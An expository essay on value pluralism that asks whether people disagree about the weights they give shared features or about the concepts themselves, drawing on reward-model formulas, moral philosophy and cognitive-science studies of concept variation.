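# Value pluralism when people use different concepts for the same task

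## What is the difference between disagreeing about weights and disagreeing about concepts?

Value pluralism is the view that there are many moral values, which do not reduce to one another or to a single underlying value. Its opposite, monism, holds that there is one ultimate value, such as pleasure or well-being, and that friendship, knowledge and the rest matter only so far as they contribute to it. The best-known pluralist is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who summed up his position in a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books: "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together." Liberty conflicts with equality, and justice with mercy, and on Berlin's account neither party to such a conflict need be mistaken. He also thought that values have no "common currency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* explains as a measure that would fix the relative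 importance of any two values in the abstract. People therefore have to strike a balance in each particular case, deciding, for example, how much liberty to trade for how much equality. Berlin did not think this made him a relativist, since people can understand ends that they do not share.

In most of Berlin's examples, both parties know what liberty and equality are but disagree about which should give way. People can also disagree about which considerations to weigh in the first place. Suppose a city asks three residents to judge three designs for a public square. Ana looks at shade and seating. Ben looks at lighting and sightlines (whether people can see across the square and be seen). Chen looks at what the place commemorates, because a street market stood there until the city cleared it. Design A puts long benches under two rows of trees. Design B is open paving under tall lamps. Design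 C keeps the old market gate, sets the traders' names in the ground around it, and adds little else. Ana picks A, Ben picks B and Chen picks C. Calling this a disagreement about values leaves open whether the three rank the same considerations differently or are considering different things.

### Features, weights and choices

Researchers who model judgments of this kind break each option into features, which are properties a judgment can depend on, such as shade. Features are the formal counterpart of concepts. A weight is a number that represents how much a feature counts for a given person, and in which direction. Few people could state their own weights, and some could not even list their features, so modellers usually infer them from preference comparisons, which are records of which of two options someone chose. They use many such records to train a reward model, which scores options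 as people would. Chatbot developers use reward models to steer their systems towards the answers people prefer.

A score is not yet a choice, and something has to connect the two. The standard link, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option $x$ a positive strength $p_x$, and the chance that $x$ beats $y$ is $p_x/(p_x+p_y)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the option's score, this becomes

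$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

Equal scores give each option a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training therefore shows whether one option should score above another, but not whether either is good. It also advises treating the formula as a local approximation to a more complex process.

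The score $r$ in this formula belongs to nobody in particular. That is harmless while people agree. When they do not, a single score has to disappoint someone, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a neat illustration. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49 per cent of people unhappy every time, and one that alternates in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. Their remedy is to give each person a score of his or her own, built from common parts:

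$$r_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, f_k(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in option $x$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that person $i$ puts on it. A person's score for an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight. Only the weights have the subscript $i$, so everyone uses the same features and people differ just in how much each one counts. This is the usual model of value disagreement. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for panels of simulated jurors, still uses it, fitting one set of features to all its annotators and separate weights for each. It lets some people put a negative weight on what others weight positively.

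Some small numbers show what the shared-feature formula can do. Pretend for the moment that Ana and Ben share a list with two items on it, shade and lighting, and that the designs have these amounts of each:

| Design | Shade | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| A (trees and benches) | 3 | 1 |
| B (open and lit) | 1 | 3 |
| C (market gate) | 1 | 1 |

Ana puts a weight of 1 on shade and 0.5 on lighting; Ben does the reverse. Then Ana scores A at 3.5 and B at 2.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula has her choosing A over B about 73 times in a hundred. Ben's scores are the mirror image, and he chooses A about 27 times in a hundred. The two want opposite things, and a pair of numbers for each of them accounts for it completely. (Berlin would have balked at the plus sign. To add shade to lighting is to assume the common currency that he denied, at least inside one person's head.)

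Now put the subscript on the features as well:

$$r_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, f_{ik}(x)$$

In this personal-feature formula, each person has their own list of features. The first item on Ana's list is shade and the first on Ben's is sightlines. The lists can differ in length, and Ana's weight on her second item cannot be compared with Ben's weight on his, because the items are different. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes an early system of this type, which added an extra feature, learned from each user's own choices, to a hand-written list. The users ended up with different features, but most of these involved some notion of speed, heading and collision avoidance, so separate lists can still be similar. Pooling everyone's items in one long list may recover the shared-feature formula, but it is hard to establish whether this always works.

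Philosophers had already drawn this distinction without the algebra. In the 1950s, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare treated morality as a matter of choosing principles and applying them to facts. Iris Murdoch rejected this whole picture, including its assumption that moral agents "all inhabit the same shared world of facts", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*. She wrote in 1956 that moral differences are "differences of vision not of choice". Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch*, connects this line with her view that a person's concepts can determine which aspects of reality they can pick out. Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, reads Murdoch as holding that people differ in which concepts they understand and use, as well as in how they apply the concepts they share.

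In Murdoch's example, a mother thinks her daughter-in-law juvenile and vulgar but comes to see her as refreshingly spontaneous by making an effort to attend to her properly. This doesn't seem to be a change of weights, because the mother may mind vulgarity as much as before but no longer sees it in the girl.

### Four ways in which concepts differ

The square allows several distinct mismatches, and they call for different remedies.

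The simplest difference in concepts is that one person has a feature which another lacks. Chen judges the designs by what they do with the memory of the market, and Ana has never thought of a square as commemorating anything. This is easy to confuse with a weight of zero, since in both cases the old gate makes no difference to what Ana chooses. If someone tells her about the market, she may look at design C again if the point had never occurred to her, but she will not if she had already considered it and given it no weight. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from developmental psychology. A young child watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more, because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume. An adult and a child who equally want fair shares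 could still disagree about whether the two glasses hold the same amount of juice.

People may also consider the same features but group them into broader or narrower concepts. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart of the public-square exercise, a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montreal to find out what makes a public space inclusive. Workshops produced 634 concepts, which the researchers and participants merged into 35 and then into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Comfort includes seating, shade, noise, temperature and cleanliness, while safety includes lighting and visibility. Ana's two features therefore fall under one criterion and Ben's two under another. Someone who thinks in terms of comfort as a whole can give the same rating to a square with trees and no benches as to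 one with benches and no trees. Ana may find one of them pleasant and the other useless, but she can't record that difference in a single mark for comfort. Chen's concern doesn't clearly fit any of the six criteria. The closest is perhaps inclusivity, which covers support for cultural and religious needs.

The merging may still have been reasonable. The participants took part in it and thought the six criteria comprehensive enough. In pilot trials, people found even six too many to judge at once, so the researchers showed three at a time. Broad categories are also common in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that "well-being" may be shorthand for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, in which case a theory that makes well-being the only value may be monist in name only.

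People can also use the same word for different concepts. Suppose Ana and Ben both say that a square should above all be welcoming. Ana means that there is somewhere shady to sit, and Ben means that he can see who is there before walking in. Ana therefore calls design A welcoming and Ben calls it forbidding, even though they would have given the same answer on a questionnaire about what matters most. The Montreal study's definition of invitingness lists both greenery and open layouts, so it covers both meanings. Rane and colleagues give the example of "motion". Followers of Aristotle used the word in a physics meant to explain changes of quality, while followers of Newton used it in a physics meant to explain projectiles, so the two groups could not have argued usefully about it. Words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" or "generous", seem especially prone to this problem. Philosophers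 call the concepts behind them thick concepts. On Bergqvist's account, one party to a deep moral disagreement may be unable to see how the other "goes on" to apply a term to new cases, or what the point of doing so would be.

The last mismatch is that people may divide the task itself into different steps. Ana compares the designs on each of her features and adds up the results. Ben considers each time of day in turn, rejects any design that fails after dark, and only then compares the rest. Chen first asks whether the city should build over the market site, and considers designs only after answering that. A weighted sum fits Ben's method badly, because no merit at noon can make up for a failure at midnight. It fits Chen's even worse, because a choice between A and B skips Chen's first question, which none of the three designs answers.

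This last case involves the system's ontology as well as its list of features. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) defines an ontology as the commitments built into a system about what exists, what one can measure, how things relate and what counts as evidence. In Mushkani's example, a street can be infrastructure, memory, risk or refuge. He argues that much work on pluralism in AI collects different preferences over an ontology that somebody has already fixed.

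### What trading off can settle

If we pretend again that Ana and Ben share a list of two features, they have a way to settle their disagreement. Adding lamps to design A until its lighting rises from 1 to 2 would raise Ana's score for it from 3.5 to 4 and Ben's from 2.5 to 3.5, the same score he gives B. Ben would then lose nothing by accepting A, and Ana would gain a good deal. Such a bargain will not always be available, and one of them may have to give way. But each can see what the other wants and what would count as a concession, and a third party with the table could propose the deal.

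Chen cannot join in, because neither more trees nor more lamps would address Chen's objection. Ana and Ben, who do not have the feature, would not know what else to offer and may not even discover that anything is missing. Chen consistently chooses C over A and over B, and a modeller whose list contains only shade and lighting has to explain this with the numbers in the table. In the table, designs A and C differ only in shade, so C can outscore A only if Chen's weight on shade is negative. By the same reasoning, Chen's weight on lighting must be negative too. The modeller will report that Chen likes neither shade nor light, and this will fit the recorded choices. If the method forbids negative weights, C can never score above A or B, and Chen's steady preference will look like noise.

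A difference in concepts can also look like indifference. When Mushkani and colleagues asked people to compare images from their retrained image generator with images from the original, about 1,100 of some 2,200 judgments were neutral. Mushkani's later paper lists several possible meanings of a neutral mark, including a balanced trade-off and too little evidence in the picture. Ben would leave the slider in the middle if shade and lighting cancelled out for him. Chen would also leave it there if both pictures showed handsome squares but neither showed any sign of the market.

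## Can every difference in concepts be redescribed as a difference in weights?

In one sense the answer is yes, and the construction is short. Write down every feature that anybody uses, put them all in one list, and give each person a weight of zero on the features that he or she does not use. For the public square the pooled list would contain shade, seating, lighting, sightlines and the memory of the market. Ana has positive weights on the first two and zeros on the rest, Ben has positive weights only on lighting and sightlines, and Chen has a single positive weight, on memory. If $F$ is the pooled list, then

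$$r_i(x)=\sum_{k\in F} w_{ik}\, f_k(x), \qquad w_{ik}=0 \text{ if feature } k \text{ is not on person } i\text{'s own list}$$

A feature with zero weight adds nothing to a score, so every score is the same as under the personal-feature formula, and so are the rankings and the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The features no longer have the subscript $i$, and the three residents now differ only in their weights.

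Other differences in concepts are only slightly harder to redescribe. If Ana and Ben mean different things by "welcoming", the list gets an entry for each meaning. If someone judges by comfort as a whole, comfort goes on the list beside shade and seating. If Ben refuses to consider a design that fails after dark, "fails after dark" becomes a feature, with a negative weight so large that no daytime merit can offset it. Chen first asks whether the city should build on the site at all, so "build nothing" becomes an option, with a feature to go with it. One could even drop the concepts and list "Ana's score", "Ben's score" and "Chen's score" as three features, with each resident giving their own score a weight of 1 and the others 0.

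That last trick works for any people and any options, which is a reason to distrust it. If anything may count as a feature, then every possible pattern of choices fits the claim that people differ only in weights, so no pattern can be evidence for it. Restricting the list of features gives the claim some content. For instance, an analyst may have to fix the list before seeing the choices, or include only concepts that people actually have.

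### A list fixed in advance

Suppose someone calls a place unsafe if it is dark or isolated, and thinks it no worse if it is both. An analyst has listed darkness and isolation as two features, each equal to 1 where the fault is present and 0 where it is absent. The person prefers a place with neither fault to one that is only dark, so the weight on darkness must be negative. The weight on isolation must be negative for the same reason. But then a place with both faults gets both penalties:

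| Place | The person's own score | Weighted sum, with −1 on each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dark nor isolated | 0 | 0 |
| Dark only | −1 | −1 |
| Isolated only | −1 | −1 |
| Dark and isolated | −1 | −2 |

This person is indifferent between the place that is only dark and the place that is dark and isolated, but any pair of negative weights ranks the only-dark place higher. With the weights in the table, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the person about a 73% chance of choosing the only-dark place, when the correct figure is 50%. Collecting more choices will not fix this, because no pair of weights fits all four rows.

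The analyst can fix this by adding a third feature, equal to 1 only where a place is both dark and isolated, with a weight of +1. The last row then becomes −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, as it should. This repair works in general, because any way of scoring options by $n$ yes-or-no features equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the features and their products, which number $2^n-1$ in all. An analyst who includes every one of these terms will never run into the problem, but there are 3 terms for two features, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty, and each needs a weight estimated for every person. A shorter list would do if the analyst knew which products mattered, but an analyst who knew that would already know the person's concept. Products also can't represent a feature missing from the original list, so no combination of darkness and isolation can capture the memory of a market.

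Another objection is that nobody holds the pooled list. Ana does not have five considerations in mind, three of which she has decided to ignore. The defender can answer that a description can fit someone's behaviour without that person having it in mind, just as mechanics describes how cyclists stay upright even if they know none. This seems right for predicting choices, but it is less convincing when one reads a zero weight as a report of Ana's attitude to the market, because she may never have had such an attitude.

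### Learning a new concept

Ana may give the market zero weight because she doesn't know about it or because she doesn't care about it. The zero is the same in both cases, so her weights cannot include everything that affects how she judges. It would be useful to know how many of them would stay the same if she heard about the market.

Decision theorists study a closely related problem called awareness growth, in which someone starts to consider a possibility that had not occurred to them before. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a person starts with probabilities over a fixed set of possibilities. When they learn something, they rule out the possibilities it excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest. This account does not cover awareness growth, because someone who acquires a new concept ends up with more possibilities than before.

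Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the possibilities out of acts and their consequences. A "state" specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. One of their examples is syphilis. Europeans already knew that sex carried a risk of disease, but after the voyages to the New World it had a consequence that nobody had taken into account. After such a discovery, a person who had considered two acts equivalent can reasonably prefer one of them, because only the other may lead to the new consequence.

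Karni and Vierø keep some things fixed when new states are added. A person's ranking of gambles with known odds stays the same, and so do the relative probabilities of the old states. If one was twice as likely as another, it still is, because the new states take probability from the old ones in proportion. Their theory concerns beliefs, so it applies to weights only by analogy, but the analogy would help the reduction. Ana's rate of exchange between shade and seating would stay the same after the news about the market, and a modeller would have only one new number to find. Without some such constraint, her old choices would be no guide to her new preferences. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint about consumer theory that a complete map of someone's preferences among the existing goods gives "absolutely no information about the new preference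 map".

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rational people can violate this constraint. In one of their examples, you know that tonight's film at the cinema will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that, because your French and German are poor, your enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. Each of your four possibilities splits in two. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the odds of a thriller against a comedy should stay the same. But you think the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore reasonably think a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before.

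A defender of the rule might say that you should have drawn this conclusion earlier, since you knew about the owner all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have, because you had not thought of language as one of the ways a film can be difficult. Another defence divides the episode into two steps, in which you first become aware of the new distinction without changing the odds, and then change them through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but concludes more cautiously that theorists need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes before they can state any rule for extending beliefs to the new set.

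Steele and Stefánsson's diagnosis matters more here than whether the rule holds. They think that new propositions change how a person understands the old ones, and in particular how the old ones relate to one another. Something similar could easily happen in the square. Once Ana knows about the market, she sees the benches in design A as standing where the stalls used to be. She might like them less for that, or more, because they would give people a place to gather there again. No one could have predicted which from the weight she used to give seating.

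The best defense of the reduction comes from de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, which argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate such cases. On its "refinement view", a person whose awareness grows learns to draw finer distinctions among possibilities. Applied to features, this would make the pooled list legitimate from the start, because the designs always differed in what they did with the market site and Ana has learned to see that difference. That seems a fair description of Ana before and after, though it does not supply her later weights in advance. A defender could stipulate that her real weights are the ones she would have if she knew everything relevant. But her present choices, which the pooled list reproduced so well, would then be poor evidence of those weights.

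### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

A weighted sum puts description in the features and evaluation in the weights, but the two may not be separable in thick concepts. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985 for concepts such as courage and cruelty, in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives selfishness as an example. To call an act selfish is to criticise it, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. In Williams's terms, the application of a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding".

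If a thick concept is a description with approval or disapproval attached, it fits easily into a weighted sum, with the description as a feature and the attitude as the sign of its weight. Hare held roughly this view, called separabilism. The usual argument against it comes from John McDowell. If the description were separable, an outsider could learn exactly which acts a community calls "courageous", and predict how it would use the word in new cases, without trying to understand what the community admires about those acts. McDowell thought this impossible, and Williams agreed that one cannot count on finding a purely descriptive word that covers the same acts. If so, nobody could fill in a model's "courageous" column by inspecting the options alone.

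Hare's best-known defence came in an exchange with Philippa Foot about the word "rude". Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing disrespect must accept that it is rude, and so must think badly of it. Hare replied that inferences of the same form go wrong with words whose values one rejects. In the encyclopedia's version of his reply, which uses the word "lewd", people can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it, and they will call it lewd only in scare quotes, if at all. Simon Blackburn went further, holding that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words, whose evaluative charge lies in how people use them. Both replies make it plausible that a speaker can use such a word without sharing the attitude. But McDowell had already granted this, since his outsider has to make sense of the community's admiration but need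 not share it.

A better reply accepts McDowell's premise. In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) concede that his argument works against the simple two-part analyses of Hare, Blackburn and others, and then offer two richer patterns of analysis. In the first, the description only limits which kinds of property can make something good. Calling a distribution "just" means that it is good because of some property it has as a distribution, without saying which. An egalitarian and someone who wants rewards to follow merit can therefore share the concept of justice and disagree about which distributions are just. In the second pattern, the description itself contains another evaluation. Integrity means sticking to a *good* goal despite temptation, so a man who kept building his beer-mat collection while the Nazis rose to power would not be showing integrity. Applying either concept requires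 value judgments, as McDowell insisted, but those judgments need only thin concepts such as "good".

Some philosophers would still object that the thick concepts come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* cites Rosalind Hursthouse's remark that even toddlers can know how to follow a rule such as "Be kind to your brother". Elstein and Hurka can accept that people often discover what is good through thick judgments, but they deny that the thick concepts come first in the order of explanation. On their view, holding to a goal shows integrity because the goal is good. They do not claim to have refuted every argument against separabilism, and probably nobody has.

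Thick concepts may well reduce to thin ones plus description, as Elstein and Hurka argue, but that would not reduce every difference in concepts to a difference in weights on a list of manageable length. They treat nepotism as caring more for one's own child, relative to a stranger, than the child's happiness warrants from a parent's point of view. If one judge thinks the proper ratio is 10 to 1 and another thinks it is 30 to 1, a parent who cares 20 times as much about her own child is nepotistic according to the first judge but not the second. The judges may detest nepotism equally, and so give it the same weight. They disagree about how much nepotism there is because each must use their own values to apply the concept, so the feature again needs a personal subscript. One can remove the subscript by listing "more than 10 times" and "more than 30 times" as separate features and letting each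 judge put weight on one of them, but the list would then need an entry for every ratio that anyone might hold.

### Differences of vision

"Vision and Choice in Morality", Murdoch's 1956 paper, calls moral differences "differences of vision". She seems almost to have had the pooled list in mind when she wrote there that ethics should "remain at the level of differences" and not try "to get behind them to a single form" (quoted in Banicki 2023). She was also attacking the assumption that one can characterise people morally only through their overt acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Iris Murdoch*). Preference comparisons record only overt acts. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example behaves beautifully to the girl throughout, so a record of her choices, and any weights fitted to it, would be the same before and after she comes to see the girl as spontaneous instead of vulgar.

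Hare's side can reasonably reply that the mother's choices may have stayed the same only because she has not yet faced the right ones. If she were offered the girl's company on a long journey, or heard a neighbour call the girl common, a difference would probably show. Her new vision would then be a disposition to choose differently, which is what a reward model is supposed to capture. But a difference in choices need not be a difference in weights, since the mother may mind vulgarity as much as ever. In a later essay, *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, Murdoch complained that her opponents made good "a movable label affixed to the world". A weight is a label of that kind, and the mother can come to see the girl differently without changing it.

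If moral differences can lie in concepts, as Murdoch holds, one might worry that some people's concepts may be so remote from ours that no common list could contain both. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense. He assumes that a conceptual scheme goes with a language, so that two people have different schemes only if one cannot translate the other's words. He then asks what could convince us that some creature had a language nobody could translate at all. We might suppose that its language organises the world differently, but organising something means arranging its parts. One can tidy the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an instruction to organise the closet and not the things in it would be baffling. Similarly, to describe how the creature's language sorts things, we would have to pick out the things it sorts, which would already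 require translating some of it.

We might instead suppose that the creature's sentences fit the whole of experience, but in a way we cannot understand. Davidson replies that sentences that fit all possible evidence are true. The alien scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he does not think we can understand, independently of our ability to translate a language, what it is for its sentences to be true.

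Davidson has no such objection to local failures of translation. People can identify a gap when most of the surrounding language translates, as it does in the square. Ana lacks Chen's feature, but she knows what a market is, what a gate is and what it means for a city to clear a site, so Chen can explain it to her. The same seems true of the mother in Murdoch's example, who shares nearly all her concepts with her earlier self. The example requires only this partial overlap, which Davidson's argument allows. His argument also gives the reduction some support, because an analyst can add to the list any concept that one resident can explain to the others.

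Davidson's treatment of partial failure is harder for both sides to accept. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A ketch and a yawl differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. Yet Davidson holds that "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us to decide" whether a difference lies in someone's concepts or in his beliefs. When Ben calls design A forbidding and Ana calls it welcoming, we can say that they mean different things by "welcoming", or that they mean the same thing and disagree about which squares are welcoming. Rane and colleagues describe the child with the two glasses in both ways at once, tracing a false belief to a missing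 concept. If Davidson is right, there may be no sharp fact about how many concepts Ana and Ben share. Some accounts of their disagreement can still be better than others, as with the yawl, but a list of what each person picked is not enough to choose between them.

### What the pooled list is good for

A planner who only wants to know how the three residents would vote on designs A, B and C loses nothing by using the pooled list. Engineers apply the same reduction when they fit one learned set of features to all their users, and they also lose nothing as long as the set is rich enough and the options don't change much.

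Explaining the votes is harder. A list that includes the memory of the market and a list that includes only shade and lighting can both reproduce Chen's choices, but the second does so by assuming that Chen dislikes trees and lamps. A planner who believed the second explanation would respond to Chen's objection by cutting down trees. She also can't tell, from a column of zero weights on the memory of the market, which residents would change their minds if she put up a sign about its history.

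New designs are the most awkward case, because the mistake can stay hidden until one arrives. Suppose no place the city has built so far is both dark and isolated. Weights of −1 on each fault will then perfectly reproduce the choices of the person who calls a place unsafe if it is dark or isolated. The first proposal for a square with both faults will score −2 when it should score −1, and the planner could not have detected the error from the earlier choices.

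## Do people in the same society use different concepts for the same task?

Ana, Ben and Chen are fictional. The residents of a real city might share their concepts and differ only in weights, in which case the formula with personal features would be unnecessary. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people differ even in what they mean by common nouns. They asked half of 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals and the other half about ten politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and saw 36 pairs of the other animals, choosing which animal in each pair was more like the target. When shown the same pair a second time, people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, but two different people agreed only about 50% of the time.

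Marti and colleagues then grouped participants who gave similar answers, using a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance and allows for people's inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They estimated that the wider population has 5 to 50 variants of each concept, using a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician.

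Participants also guessed how many people in 100 would give the same answer as they had. They tended to say about two thirds, almost regardless of the true figure. Even people who gave rare answers usually thought they were in the majority. If this is typical, Ana and Ben could argue about a "welcoming" square for a long time before either suspected that they meant different things by the word.

The 50% figure probably does not measure how often two people give the same answer. On a question with two answers, random pairs will match about half the time even when opinion splits evenly, and 82% of the time when nine in ten people choose the same answer. An average of 50% would therefore require an even split on nearly every question, but on some questions at least 80% of participants agreed. Marti and colleagues also report figures as low as 33% for individual concepts, which simple matching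 could not produce. The grouping does not depend on the 50% figure, because it uses only people's answers and the 88% figure.

### Could these be differences in weights?

Most people know that a penguin is a bird, like a chicken, and that it swims in the sea, like a whale. Someone who says that a penguin is more like a whale may give more weight to habitat and less to ancestry. If so, Marti and colleagues counted different sets of weights as different concepts.

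Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found some evidence that people use different concepts for the same task. They gave 48 people 150 questions that set an animal's biological class against its habitat and other associations. Most people relied heavily on biological class, but a minority relied on it much less. In a second experiment, 80 people answered similar questions about both animals and artefacts, such as whether a train is more like a motorcycle (another vehicle) or a platform (where one finds trains). People who favoured biological class for animals also tended to favour category for artefacts, as one would expect if each person gives category a similar weight across subjects. But the correlation was 0.33, so each tendency accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other.

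The second experiment by Marti and colleagues more directly addresses the objection that people differ only in how they weight features. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and 1,000 others then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of them. There were 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, similar to before, and people repeated their own answers 86% of the time. Nearly everyone said that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. If people differed only in their weights, they would have given the same answers, because the question was whether the seal has the feature, not how much the feature counts.

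This is some evidence against the objection, but it isn't decisive. Two people may find a seal equally graceful but differ in how graceful it must be before they say yes. They may also mean different things by "graceful", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. That would still be a difference in concepts, though perhaps not in the concept of a seal. The design also couldn't detect a feature that only one person uses, because the researchers kept an adjective only if it came up more than once. They would have removed anything like Chen's concern with the market before the 1,000 raters took part.

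Duan and Lupyan describe a clearer example, which involves no weighing. A US government survey on tobacco asks people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. When Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad (2000) asked respondents what they had counted, about half had considered only puffs that they inhaled, while the rest had included all puffs. For 23%, a cigarette counted only if they had finished it, but for 54% a single puff was enough. Across the 37 concepts in the study, only 51% of respondents accepted the most popular interpretation. Two people with identical smoking histories could therefore give opposite answers without disagreeing about how important anything is.

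### Sorting trees and physics problems

In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked three groups who work with trees for a living to sort the names of trees into groups. The taxonomists and park maintenance workers both sorted mainly by physical form, and differed only in how much weight they gave to particular physical features. The landscapers used different concepts from the other two professions, sorting the trees by what people can use them for.

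When the landscapers had to reason about which trees would share a property such as a disease, they set aside their own groups and relied on something closer to the botanical ones. They evidently had both sets of concepts and chose between them according to the task. A modeller who had only watched them sort trees would have predicted these other judgments badly.

In Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), *Tall is typical*, 24 tree experts and 20 novices rated 48 kinds of tree on how good an example of a tree each one was. Neither group rated the most average tree highest, though one might expect it to be the best example. Novices preferred familiar trees, while experts preferred tall ones that do not spread like weeds. The experts seem to have had an ideal in mind, even though "tree" looks like a purely descriptive word.

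*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) reports the best-known sorting experiment of this kind. Eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates grouped 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, so a problem about a plane could go with one about a spring. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, says the study established a paradigm in which novices sort by "surface features" and experts by "deep structure".

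Later work has made the contrast between experts and novices less sharp. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mostly on deep structure but did worse when problems shared misleading surface features. Novices relied mostly, but not only, on surface features. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave some of the original problems to three introductory classes and got different results from Chi and colleagues, because the beginners varied widely in expertise.

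The physics case also differs from the square in that one side is better at the task. An undergraduate who has no concept of conserved energy can't make up for this by giving less weight to inclined planes, so the case is a good example of a difference that weights don't capture. But it is a poor example of value pluralism, since the undergraduate is taking the course to stop seeing the problems in terms of inclined planes.

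### Planning with part of the picture

People also leave things out when they think about tasks they understand well. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) had participants move through on-screen mazes in which every obstacle was visible. They then asked how aware participants had been of each obstacle, and in some experiments tested their memory of the obstacles. Participants were more aware of the obstacles that mattered for choosing a good route, and remembered them better.

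Ho and colleagues call the simplified picture that a person plans with a construal. In their model, the value of a construal $c$ is

$$V(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan a person would make if $c$ were the whole maze, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles in $c$. Suppose that a maze has seven obstacles, and that someone who considers only two of them would still find the best route. Including the other five would raise the cost by 5 without improving the plan, so the person does better to ignore them.

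Two people who start from opposite corners of this maze may therefore notice different obstacles, even if they have the same abilities and both want to reach the exit quickly. Anyone who infers people's aims from their movements may have to infer their construals too. But in the model, everyone with the same start and exit has the same best construal. The experiments show that people plan with fewer details than they can see, and that which details they use depends on what they are trying to do. They provide much less evidence that two people with the same goal use different details.

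The same is true of how people divide a task into steps. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, asked 806 people to find their way around 30 small networks of connected places and say which places they would use as subgoals. Of the rules the researchers compared, the one that best matched people's choices was to pick places that lie on many of the shortest routes, which reduces planning. This explains why a person would break up a journey at a junction, but not why Ben would divide a day in the square into hours while Ana compares benches.

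### Who should get the kidney?

People have more room to differ about what is relevant in moral tasks, which have no equivalent of a shortest route. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), 100 participants each proposed four attributes of patients that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Eighty said that it should consider age, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Fifty-three named health-related behaviour such as drinking, 44 named general health, 18 named dependents and 9 named criminal record. For each of these attributes, some participants said that the policy ought not to consider it, including ten who said this about age.

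The researchers kept the top three categories and asked 289 other people to choose between imaginary patients who differed only in age, drinking and whether they had had skin cancer. They meant this as a proof of concept, and with so few categories they could show everyone all 28 pairs of patients. But a participant who cared about a patient's children could not express that in their choices.

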